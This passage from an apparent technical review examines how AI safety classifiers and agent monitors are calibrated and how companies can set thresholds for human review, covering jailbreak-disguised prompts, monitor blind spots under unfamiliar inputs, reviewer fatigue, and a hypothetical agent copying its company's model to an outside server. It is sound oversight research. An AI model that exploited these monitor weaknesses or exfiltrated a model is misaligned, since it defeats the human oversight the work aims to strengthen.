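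Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard, a classifier with an explicit assumption about the base rate. It measures how well a text fits the label "unsafe" and how well it fits "safe", and the difference is an estimate of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They turn this estimate into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe cases are equally common. A user with a different base rate could substitute it at that step, but they point out that users often don't know their base rate.

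The correction can also understate the risk, because a benchmark's harmless cases may be harder to classify than ordinary ones. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts written to sound unsafe, whereas most users ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. If ordinary harmless requests score 0.99 only a tenth as often as the benchmark's do, the likelihood ratio at that score is ten times higher, and the risk is 91% rather than the 50% the simple correction gives.

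A change in the mix of cases can also disturb their ranking if base rates differ by topic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related point that a 1% failure rate in the model a classifier protects matters much more in a common category of harm than in a rare one. Suppose a classifier was calibrated on sets of hacking and chemistry requests that were each half harmful, but in real traffic 10% of the hacking requests and 0.1% of the chemistry requests are harmful. A hacking request with a score of 0.9 then has a 50% risk of being harmful, and a chemistry request with a score of 0.99 has a 9% risk. The riskier request has the lower score, and no single adjustment to all the scores can put the two in the right order.

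### Training that rewards certainty

Once a classifier gets all its training examples right, it can reduce the logarithmic penalty further only by assigning higher probabilities to the correct labels. Long training can therefore push the two logits further apart than the classifier's accuracy on new cases justifies.

Reinforcement learning can remove any incentive for a model to be calibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning in three sizes of the Qwen3 model, trained to classify prompts from OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Supervised training used labelled verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the model reasoned before answering and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whether it gave that verdict a probability of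 51% or 99.9%. The expected calibration error was 4–5% after supervised training and 11–12% after reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning gave slightly higher accuracy. The untrained models were already overconfident, with errors of 16–24%, and reinforcement learning left most of their verdicts close to certainty.

The reasoning is part of the cause. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled many answers from the untrained models on this task, the verdict word had a probability above 0.99 in 95–100% of them. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different prompt that had led to the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped in 92–100% of cases, and the new verdict word still had a probability near 1. The reasoning has already settled the verdict before the model writes it, so the score measures how clearly the reasoning points to a verdict and is only weak evidence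 of whether that reasoning is right.

The simplest kind of overconfidence multiplies every logit difference by the same factor. Scores above 0.5 become too high and scores below 0.5 become too low, but their order stays the same. Hu estimated this factor for six general-purpose models, and it ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With a factor of 9, a score of 0.99 should have been about 0.62, and a score of 0.01 about 0.38. In practice, extreme overconfidence can also damage the order, because many cases become tied when their scores round to 0 or 1. A base-rate error instead makes all the scores too high or all of them too low.

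Training on a single verdict word can also teach a classifier to rely on alarming phrases. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several classifiers a few words at a time. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when an alarming phrase appeared, and in one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" within the prompt flipped the verdict. Because this error depends on the content of each case, it does disturb the ranking. A harmless request with an alarming phrase can score higher than a harmful one without it.

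The same trained LLaDA-Guard model ranked cases better when its score came from comparing how well the text fits each label (average AUPRC of 0.916 over five benchmarks) than when it came from reading off the verdict word (0.889). AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the share of flags that are correct over all thresholds. Like AUROC, it depends on the scores only through their order, but unlike AUROC, it also varies with the base rate.

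### A different policy

Two policies can agree on which requests are worse but set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. A classifier trained on the stricter policy will give scores that are too high for a user with the looser one, but its ranking of requests will still be useful.

Aegis Guard, for example, comes in a Defensive and a Permissive version. When Liu and colleagues entered a single space as the request, the Defensive version gave a 71% probability that it was unsafe, and the Permissive version gave 47%. The Defensive version had the larger calibration error on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (30.2% against 15.7%) but the smaller one on Aegis's own benchmark (16.4% against 22.6%), so which version is better calibrated depends on whose labels define harm.

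A more serious problem arises when the classifier's policy and the benchmark cover different kinds of harm. Google's ShieldGemma classifier has a policy that covers only four types of harm. On Hu's items it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless cases but missed 50.2% of the harmful ones, including most of those in BeaverTails, a benchmark with a much broader list of harms. A harmful request outside the policy can get a lower score than a harmless one that touches on a forbidden subject. Raising all the scores would leave it lower, so the user has to change the policy. ShieldGemma accepts a guideline along with each request, and Artificial Analysis wrote a broader one for it, but noted that this made the task "broader, not easier".

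Part of a classifier's apparent error may come from the benchmark's labels. Hu had two language models relabel 150 of the test items and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On XSTest, both models' labels matched the original labels perfectly. On Aegis, their kappas with the original labels were only 0.68 and 0.61, although the kappa between the two models was 0.91. These figures are rough because there were only 25 items per benchmark, but they suggest that label problems may explain some of the apparent error on Aegis.

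A classifier asked to judge a response can also be influenced by the request. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe request and to an unsafe one, then asked several classifiers to judge the response. Qwen3Guard flagged it 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe request. LLaDA-Guard's rate rose by 6 points, and ShieldGemma's didn't change. This error raises the scores of refusals to harmful requests, so when the requests are mixed, refusals can score higher than harmful responses.

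The order can even reverse when the score is used to predict a different outcome. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, studied a score based on a model's internal states that was good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. But among harmful prompts disguised to get past the model's safeguards, it tended to give lower scores to the ones that succeeded, so it was a bad guide to whether harm would follow, even though it was a reasonable guide to harmful intent.

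### Unfamiliar inputs

Inputs unlike the training data can distort the level of a classifier's scores, how it ranks cases, or both. When Luo and colleagues rewrote prompts in ways their score had not been trained on, its calibration and threshold deteriorated before its ranking did, which a user checking only the AUROC would miss. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a group of safety classifiers fell from an AUROC of 85% to chance while their average confidence fell by only 14%. A user monitoring only confidence would have missed that the classifiers could no longer rank cases.

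*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports another case in which the ranking failed. The paper tested probes that detect dangerous combinations of images and text, with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms on one benchmark. On another benchmark, the false-alarm rate was 79.5%. Resetting the thresholds on the new benchmark's harmless cases necessarily brought the rate back to about 5%, because the same cases were used to set and test the thresholds. But the probes no longer ranked dangerous inputs above harmless ones, and changing a threshold doesn't change the ranking.

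Unfamiliar inputs sometimes lower a classifier's confidence instead of making it overconfident. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. The developers set the confidence threshold so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of cases. Without their calibration method, it decided only 34–42% of cases on three unseen benchmarks, because its confidence fell below the threshold on most of them.

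A classifier's calibration error can depend on which model wrote the response. Liu and colleagues tested classifiers on ten chatbots' responses to disguised harmful requests. The calibration error of WildGuard, one of the strongest classifiers they tested, ranged from 9.2% on responses from Qwen to 37.3% on those from Koala.

### How large the errors are

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad survey of these errors, with nine classifiers from 2023 and 2024 and 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The worst averages were about 28% on both tasks. Several of the classifiers gave most of their verdicts a confidence of 90–100%. (These figures, like most of those below, concern confidence in the verdict, not the risk of harm.)

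In their most quoted result, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9% on requests that people had disguised to get past safeguards. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, at a single threshold, so a high F1 doesn't show that a classifier ranks cases well. In a collection where 87% of the requests are harmful, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 93% even though it doesn't rank the requests at all.

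The two figures also limit how much of WildGuard's calibration error could come from overconfidence. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of its verdicts can be wrong. Overconfidence can then add at most about 13 points to the calibration error, because even when a classifier is always certain, its confidence exceeds its accuracy only by the share of verdicts it gets wrong. If the F1 and the calibration error describe the same requests, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that deserved more confidence than WildGuard gave them.

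Lek and colleagues tested 12 existing classifiers, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 from the first survey, alongside their own. The table shows a selection. AUPRC is an average over six benchmarks, but the other columns also include a seventh that contains only harmless requests.

| Classifier | AUPRC | Calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
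| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4% | 25.8% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard 8B ranked cases best, but its calibration error was larger than that of Llama Guard 3, which ranked them considerably worse. Qwen3Guard's error ranged from 3% on one set of responses to 27% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, so its average error is a poor guide to the error a particular user should expect.

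The most striking logarithmic score is Llama Guard 4's 1.69, which is much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every case a 50% risk. Yet its Brier score is about half the 0.25 it would get that way. This contrast suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some very confident mistakes.

These results don't show that calibration has improved since the first survey. Both groups tested WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured an error of 33.8%, and Lek and colleagues measured 20.6%. On ToxicChat the figures were 19.8% and 8.0%. The classifier was the same, so the difference presumably comes from details such as the prompt format or how the error was calculated. Of the existing classifiers that Lek and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3, from 2024, had the lowest average error, and its successor did worse.

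General-purpose models are worse calibrated than dedicated classifiers when people use them as moderators. In Hu's tests, their confidence averaged 94%, but they were right 74% of the time. Their calibration errors ranged from 12.7% to 36.8%, compared with 8–18% for the four dedicated classifiers. The dedicated classifiers were tested on slightly fewer benchmarks, some of which overlapped with their training data.

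An overall figure doesn't show how much a model's errors differ between harmful and harmless cases. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall error of the five models in the main ranking, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Weng and colleagues found that forecasting the training data's base rate for every input gave a lower average error than using a model's scores averaged over all 15 wordings.

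Buyers can't always find figures on how well a classifier's scores match the actual risk. The comparison by Artificial Analysis, made in partnership with NVIDIA, covers detection, false alarms and speed. But it first converts every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", so it can't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk.

### What OpenAI tells users about its scores

OpenAI used to warn that its moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to older documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI described the current model's scores as calibrated and "designed to represent the probability" that content violates its policies. One purpose of the calibration was to let customers keep their thresholds when OpenAI released a new model.

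OpenAI is more cautious in its current guide. It describes each score as the model's confidence that the input belongs to a category, and warns that customers' own rules based on the scores "may need recalibration over time" as it upgrades the model. It also advises against blocking inputs automatically based on their scores.

Even if the scores are calibrated as OpenAI intended, they are calibrated for its policies and a particular mix of content. A customer with rarer violations would still need the correction in odds, and a customer with a different policy would need new labels. If a customer sends an image without text, the model returns 0 for categories that it can check only in text, such as harassment. Those zeros aren't estimates of risk, because the model didn't check the image for those categories.

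## Thresholds set by weighing the cost of review against the cost of a miss

A company whose monitor gives a transcript a 3% risk of harm still has to decide whether someone should read it. Meteorologists turn probabilities into decisions like this with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a user who can pay a cost C for protection, such as gritting a road, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if the bad weather comes. Protection costs C whatever happens. With a probability p of bad weather, doing nothing costs pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper when

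C < pL, or equivalently p > C/L

C/L is the cost-loss ratio. Richardson found only a few studies of real users, which estimated the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. With a ratio of 0.125, a road authority should grit when the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%.

In this simple form, the model assumes that protection always works, that users can quantify their costs and losses, and that they care only about their average expense over many cases. It also needs an accurate p, because the rule compares p with a fixed number.

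### The two monitors at a threshold of 2%

Suppose reviewing a transcript costs 1 unit and missing a harmful one costs 50, so C/L is 0.02, or 2%. A company with no monitor knows only the base rate of 1%. Because that is below 2%, its best policy is to review nothing and accept 100 misses, at a cost of 5,000. The table compares this cost with the cost of following each monitor.

| Policy | Transcripts reviewed | Harmful ones missed | Total cost |
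|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, taken at face value | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Monitor B | 2,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Monitor A, recalibrated | 1,000 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Monitor A's lowest score is 0.1, so a company that reads the scores as probabilities reviews every transcript. That costs twice as much as having no monitor, despite A's AUROC of 0.935. Replacing A's scores with the observed harm rates makes A the best option by a wide margin. Monitor B ranks the transcripts much worse, but it saves the company 1,000 without any correction.

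If A's scores are taken at face value, using A is never better than having no monitor, whatever the costs. When C/L is below 0.01, using A means reviewing everything, which is also the best policy without a monitor. Between 0.01 and 0.1, it still means reviewing everything, although reviewing nothing would cost less. Between 0.1 and 0.5, it means reviewing the top 1,000 transcripts, but only 9.2% of those are harmful, too few to justify the cost. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it means reviewing the top 200, and their harm rate of 30% is again too low. Above 0.9, it means reviewing nothing.

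### When a wrong level does no damage

Misstating the level of risk changes a decision only if the stated risk and the true risk lie on opposite sides of the threshold. At a threshold of 2%, the company should review the transcripts with A's two higher scores anyway, because their true risks, 30% and 4%, are also above 2%. All of the extra cost comes from reviewing the 9,000 transcripts scored at 0.1, whose true risk is 0.09%.

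For a case with true risk f, a wrong decision costs the difference between C and fL. Reviewing one of those 9,000 transcripts costs 1 and prevents an average loss of about 0.04, so it wastes about 0.96. The total waste over the whole group is 8,600, which is the difference between 10,000 and 1,400.

*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* warns that decisions are especially sensitive to miscalibration for risks near the threshold. A small error can push such a case to the wrong side, but this does little harm because acting and not acting are almost equally good choices there. Errors do more harm when they move cases a long way across the threshold, as A's do.

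The Brier score may reveal little about a particular decision. If A's scores are squared, their Brier score is still worse than that of a constant 1% forecast. But the lowest squared score, 0.01, is below the 2% threshold, so the company reviews the right 1,000 transcripts and pays 1,400, as it would after perfect recalibration. This result is luck, because if a miss cost 200 instead of 50, the threshold would be 0.005 and the company would again review everything, paying 10,000 instead of 2,600.

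The choice of formula for combining two tools' probabilities can likewise be harmless when it doesn't change the decision. If one tool gives a case a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8, averaging yields 0.55 and multiplying the odds yields 0.63. Either result leads to action at a threshold of 0.5, but only the second does at 0.6. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that accuracy at a threshold of one half can hide such differences.

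### Net benefit and the evidence from medicine

Medical researchers judge risk models by a closely related measure, net benefit:

NB = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the threshold, N the number of patients, TP the number of patients the model flags who have the disease, and FP the number of flagged patients who don't. At a threshold of 20%, the weight t/(1 − t) is one quarter, which suits a doctor who would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

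At a threshold of 2%, the net benefit is −0.0102 for A at face value, 0.0020 for B and 0.0073 for A recalibrated. Net benefit is measured in true positives, each worth L − C, or 49, in this example. Multiplying by 49 and by the 10,000 transcripts gives savings of −5,000, 1,000 and 3,600 relative to having no monitor.

Using a model to choose whom to treat can be worse than treating everyone or treating no one, and *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple test for each. A model beats treating no one exactly when the disease rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below the threshold. B passes both tests at a 2% threshold, since the harm rate is 3% among the cases it flags and 0.5% among the rest. An overseer can run the first test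 on ordinary review results, but the second requires reading a sample of transcripts that the monitor would have let through.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, investigated how much damage miscalibration does. They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate (1%, 20% or 70%) and AUROC (from 0.57 to 0.998). They then distorted the true risks without changing their order. Some distortions raised or lowered all the risks by shifting their log-odds by up to 2. Others made the risks too extreme or too moderate.

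Miscalibration always lowered net benefit, and sometimes it made the model worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. Overestimating risk could make the model worse than treating nobody when the threshold was above the event rate, and underestimating risk could make it worse than treating everybody when the threshold was below it. Risk estimates that were too extreme could do both. Estimates that were too moderate reduced the benefit but never made the model worse than either policy. The loss was smaller when the model ranked patients well and when the threshold was close to the event rate.

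Van Calster and Vickers also tested a real model, which predicted whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign. They built it on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where the figure was 27%. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predictions were too extreme. For thresholds up to 0.15, the model did worse than assuming that every patient's tissue was benign, and for thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90, it did worse than assuming that no patient's was. Recalibration removed both problems, but Van Calster and Vickers fitted and tested the correction on the same Indiana patients, which favours the corrected model.

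A version of the Framingham score, which predicts heart disease and stroke, overestimated ten-year risk in British patients. Among them, 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed cardiovascular disease. Using the score to decide whom to treat was worse than treating nobody when the risk threshold for treatment was about 20% or higher.

Monitor A is in the same position, since it overstates risk and the 2% threshold is above the 1% base rate. Its good ranking doesn't protect it because its errors are much larger than the simulated ones. The largest shift in the simulation changed the odds by a factor of about 7, while A's lowest score overstates the odds by a factor of about 125. Errors of that size are plausible for safety classifiers, since a fall in the base rate from 50% to 1% alone produces a factor of 99.

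### Why two skill scores can disagree

Richardson measures the worth of a forecast by its relative economic value, which is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

V = (E_C − E_F) / (E_C − E_P)

E_C is the expense of the best policy that uses only the base rate, E_F is the expense of following the forecast, and E_P is the expense with perfect knowledge. In the example, E_C is 5,000 and E_P is 100. V is 0.20 for B, 0.73 for A with recalibration and −1.02 for A without recalibration.

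The value of the same forecast can differ greatly between users. With H for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate, ō for the base rate and α for C/L, the formula becomes

V = [min(α, ō) − Fα(1 − ō) + Hō(1 − α) − ō] / [min(α, ō) − ōα]

For a yes-or-no forecast, V reaches its maximum of H − F when C/L equals the base rate. Richardson shows this with a single forecast of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. Users with a C/L of about 0.3 got about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value. Probability forecasts helped a wider range of users because each user could act at a different threshold.

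The results were more puzzling for forecasts of heavy rain made five days ahead. Heavy rain meant more than 20 mm in a day and had a base rate of 0.02. The forecasts seemed nearly worthless by the Brier skill score, which was only 0.06, but good by the ROC skill score, which was 0.65. The ROC skill score rescales the AUROC so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Richardson explains the gap between the Brier skill score and the ROC skill score by the users each one represents. The Brier skill score equals the total saving of a group of users whose cost-loss ratios (C/L) are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them. Most of those users have a C/L far above 0.02 and would rarely act on a forecast of such a rare event. The users who benefit have a low C/L, and their maximum value is about 0.6, close to the ROC skill score.

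Recalibrated A is perfectly calibrated but has the same gap. Its Brier skill is only 0.18, while its ROC skill is 0.87 and its value reaches 0.83 for a user with a C/L of 0.01. Its highest harm rate is 30%, so users with a C/L above 0.30 never act on it. If users' C/Ls are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is 70% of them. A low Brier skill score for a rare harm is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is useless. Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, likewise concludes that forecasts with minimal Brier skill may be of substantial value to some users.

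An overseer worried about severe harm has a low C/L, as Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* predicts for anyone facing a high-impact event. The ROC skill score measures only potential value, though the low C/L makes it look like the better guide. Potential value is what users would get if each had found the right threshold for the scores as issued. A's ROC skill is 0.87 both before and after recalibration, even though its value to the company is negative before.

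A company that knows its C/L can avoid both averages by calculating the cost at that threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends net benefit for this, and the Brier or logarithmic score when the threshold is uncertain. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) explain in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 100%.

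A Murphy diagram plots the average loss at every threshold, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. If one tool's curve is lower at every threshold, every user should prefer that tool. Among the solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared, the one from the US weather agency NOAA had a lower average loss than the Korean agency's at every threshold.

### How well the model fits oversight

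A human reviewer can miss harm or find it too late, whereas gritting a road usually prevents ice. Richardson's more general version of the rule replaces L with the part of the loss that action can prevent. If reviewers catch only 60% of the harmful transcripts they read, the preventable loss is 30 and the threshold rises from 2% to 3.3%. The harm rate in B's top group is 3%, so reading that group would cost more than the loss it prevents, and B has no value. Recalibrated A still selects the same 1,000 transcripts, but its total cost rises from 1,400 to 3,240.

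Late review has the same effect. Companies often review transcripts after the agent has acted, when some of the damage is done. If 30 of the 50 units are lost by then, the threshold is 5%, and A's middle group, with a 4% harm rate, is no longer worth reading.

Reviewers can also raise false alarms. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) counts both kinds of reviewer error in the cost of review. For a reviewer who is right with probability a, and whose false alarms cost F each, comparing review with doing nothing gives

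p > [C + (1 − a)F] / [aL + (1 − a)F]

With 95% accuracy and a cost of 10 for wrongly stopping legitimate work, the threshold is 3.1%, again just too high for B.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes instead that every item has the same risk r of being wrong after review. The rule becomes p > C/L + r, and if the right side reaches 1, review is never worthwhile. A constant r suits copying figures from documents, where a reviewer can introduce new errors. It suits transcript review less well, because reading a harmless transcript doesn't make it harmful.

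A miss, such as an agent copying a company's model to an outside server, is harder to price. Richardson proposes using the company's preferences instead. The company compares paying for review with certainty to a gamble with some probability of the worst outcome. The threshold is the probability at which it is indifferent between the two. A company especially averse to large losses will choose a threshold below C/L, whereas imperfect review raises the threshold.

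A single threshold also makes sense only if all misses are equally bad. A 1% risk of losing 1,000 units should be reviewed before a 10% risk of losing 20, because the expected loss is 10 units in the first case and 2 in the second. When losses differ this much, even a perfect ranking by probability of harm can put cases in the wrong order for review.

When a miss is penalized far more heavily than a review, the monitor can become almost irrelevant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested a guard that decides whether a coding agent's actions need human approval. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked and 1 for escalating a safe one. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. But 83 of the 125 test actions were dangerous, many of them chosen to be difficult, so a guard would have had to be nearly perfect to justify letting anything through.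 Turan acknowledges that the result depends on the 50:1 ratio.

Turan also simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only 64% of actions. Turan assumed the shape of this decline rather than measuring it in real people. Still, the simulation shows that the cost-loss rule, by treating each case separately, leaves out how reviewing one transcript can make the next review less reliable.

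The rule also requires a probability estimate that doesn't depend on the costs, but language models may change their estimates when the costs change. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers how likely a patch was to fail its tests and whether to accept it. In one version of the prompt, both kinds of mistake cost the same, while in the other, accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much as rejecting a good one. Rejecting a bad patch cost nothing, so the correct threshold for rejection in the second version was a failure probability of 1/(10 + 1), or 9.1%, instead of the 10% that C/L would give.

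The patch and the evidence were the same in both versions, so the probabilities should have been too. The reported probabilities differed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the difference was not clearly larger than the variation between identical prompts. Three of the four reviewers reported lower risks on average when told that bad patches carried a high cost. With the 10:1 costs in the prompt, the reviewers' decisions cost between 1.4 and 3.7 per pair of patches, while rejecting every patch would have cost 1.

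Kudum and colleagues then applied the 9.1% threshold in code to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, which lowered the cost to between 1.00 and 1.13. The threshold was the same, so the improvement came from the probabilities. A developer can get this benefit by asking the model only for a risk estimate and having the software account for the costs.

Even then, the reviewers did no better than rejecting every patch. When Kudum and colleagues calibrated the scores and combined them with a separate monitor's, the system still accepted no patches at 10:1. Half the patches in the test were bad by design, so it took strong evidence in a patch's favour to bring its estimated chance of being bad below 9.1%. The scores didn't separate good patches from bad ones well enough to do that.

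## Thresholds set by a permitted false-alarm rate

A company that can't quantify the harm of a missed case can still decide what rate of false alarms it will tolerate. If the limit is 1%, it scores cases it knows to be harmless and finds the score that only 1% of them exceed. The monitor then flags every case above that score. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach in statistics, which is to limit the false-alarm rate and catch as many harmful cases as possible within that limit.

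The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it works even for a tool that misstates the risk. With a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, A flags its top 1,000 transcripts, at an actual rate of 9.2%. The cost-based rule selected the same transcripts, but only after the company had recalibrated A.

However, a limit on false alarms does not account for costs or the base rate. With a limit of 5%, A can flag only its top 200 transcripts, and at the earlier prices the company pays 2,200 instead of 1,400. If only 0.1% of transcripts were harmful, the harm rate in A's middle group would fall from 4% to about 0.4%, which is too low to justify a review, but a 10% limit would still send that group to the reviewers.

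Companies that block requests automatically may need much lower false-alarm limits than the 5% or 10% common in research. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier defence against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation, both of which limited its use.

The rule also assumes that the harmless cases a monitor meets in use will score like the ones that set the threshold.

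### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The obvious method is to set the threshold at the score that 5% of the harmless cases in a sample exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with 1,000 datasets, each containing about 500 harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate was above 5% for about half of the datasets, because a sample is roughly as likely to put the threshold too low as too high.

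A company that wants 95% confidence has to set a stricter threshold. Suppose it uses the highest score among n harmless cases. Somewhere on the scale is the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed, and the threshold is too low only if all n cases fell below that point. Each does so with probability 0.95, so for independent cases the chance of failure is 0.95ⁿ. The company needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

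which means 59 harmless cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

With only 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score of all, and the monitor may catch very little above it. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. Using the r-th highest of n scores fails if fewer than r of the cases lie above the 5% point, which has probability

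Σ C(n, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to r − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With 100 cases, the chance of failure is 3.7% for the second-highest score and 11.8% for the third-highest, so the company has to use the second-highest. Only one of its 100 cases then lies above the threshold, even though the limit is 5%. With 372 cases it can use the twelfth-highest, which leaves 11 cases, or 3%, above.

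Conformal risk control is less demanding. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average runs over the possible calibration samples as well as the new case. A particular company's threshold may therefore exceed the limit. If k of the n harmless cases lie above the threshold, the condition for a 5% limit is

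(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05

Nineteen cases are enough for a threshold under this condition, and a sample of 100 can have four cases above it instead of one.

The method can limit other kinds of error too, as long as moving the threshold in one direction never makes the error worse. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the error can exceed the limit by almost any amount. False alarms meet the condition, since raising the threshold never adds one. A combined measure of reviews and misses doesn't meet it, because raising the threshold reduces reviews but adds misses.

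Conformal risk control requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that real data may violate this. The 95% guarantee is stricter. It requires independent cases from a single population, so fifty-nine excerpts from one transcript would not meet it.

### Alarms that compound within a task

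A monitor that checks an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in a single task. If each check on a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401

or 40%. Over 20 checks it is 64%. Real checks on the same task are often related, and Gao gives the limits on how much that matters. If all ten checks always raised the alarm together, the rate per task would stay at 5%. If no two ever did, it would be 50%. The rate per check therefore doesn't determine the rate per task, however many checks the company measures.

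*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers monitoring image generators at each step of producing an image, describes two remedies. A company can set the threshold from the highest score in each harmless task, or it can divide the false-alarm limit by the number of checks. Dividing the limit requires more data. With a 5% limit and ten checks, each check has a limit of 0.5%, and certifying even one check with 95% confidence takes 598 harmless tasks, compared with 59 when using the highest scores.

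In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads the activations of Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI, at every token. They trained it on about a million passages from agent transcripts, which a language-model judge had labelled as harmful or harmless. Because a single false flag can interrupt a legitimate session, they set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts triggered any alarm. In the wholly harmless test transcripts, the probe flagged 0.8% of passages, and 5.4% of transcripts contained at least one flag.

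At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model reading the text, caught 72.7% under the same false-alarm limit. With a limit of 1%, the probe caught 65.0% and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied alarms that stop a model while it is still writing. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score crosses a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using complete sequences, once with conformal risk control and once with a high-probability guarantee. They tested the monitor on mathematics solutions that a reward model scored step by step, and on two collections of harmful and harmless conversations.

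They compared these simple thresholds with e-valuators, which learn how the scores of good and bad sequences usually develop and accumulate evidence as a sequence unfolds. The simple thresholds kept false alarms within the limits, but one version of the e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on solutions written by Mistral-7B, a small language model. The simple thresholds were competitive with e-valuators at catching wrong solutions and caught them earlier, about halfway through.

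The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs on one conversation dataset, using a classifier trained for it, but fewer than 80% on the other, using scores from Llama Guard. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics reward model with Mistral's confidence in the words it wrote, detection at a limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

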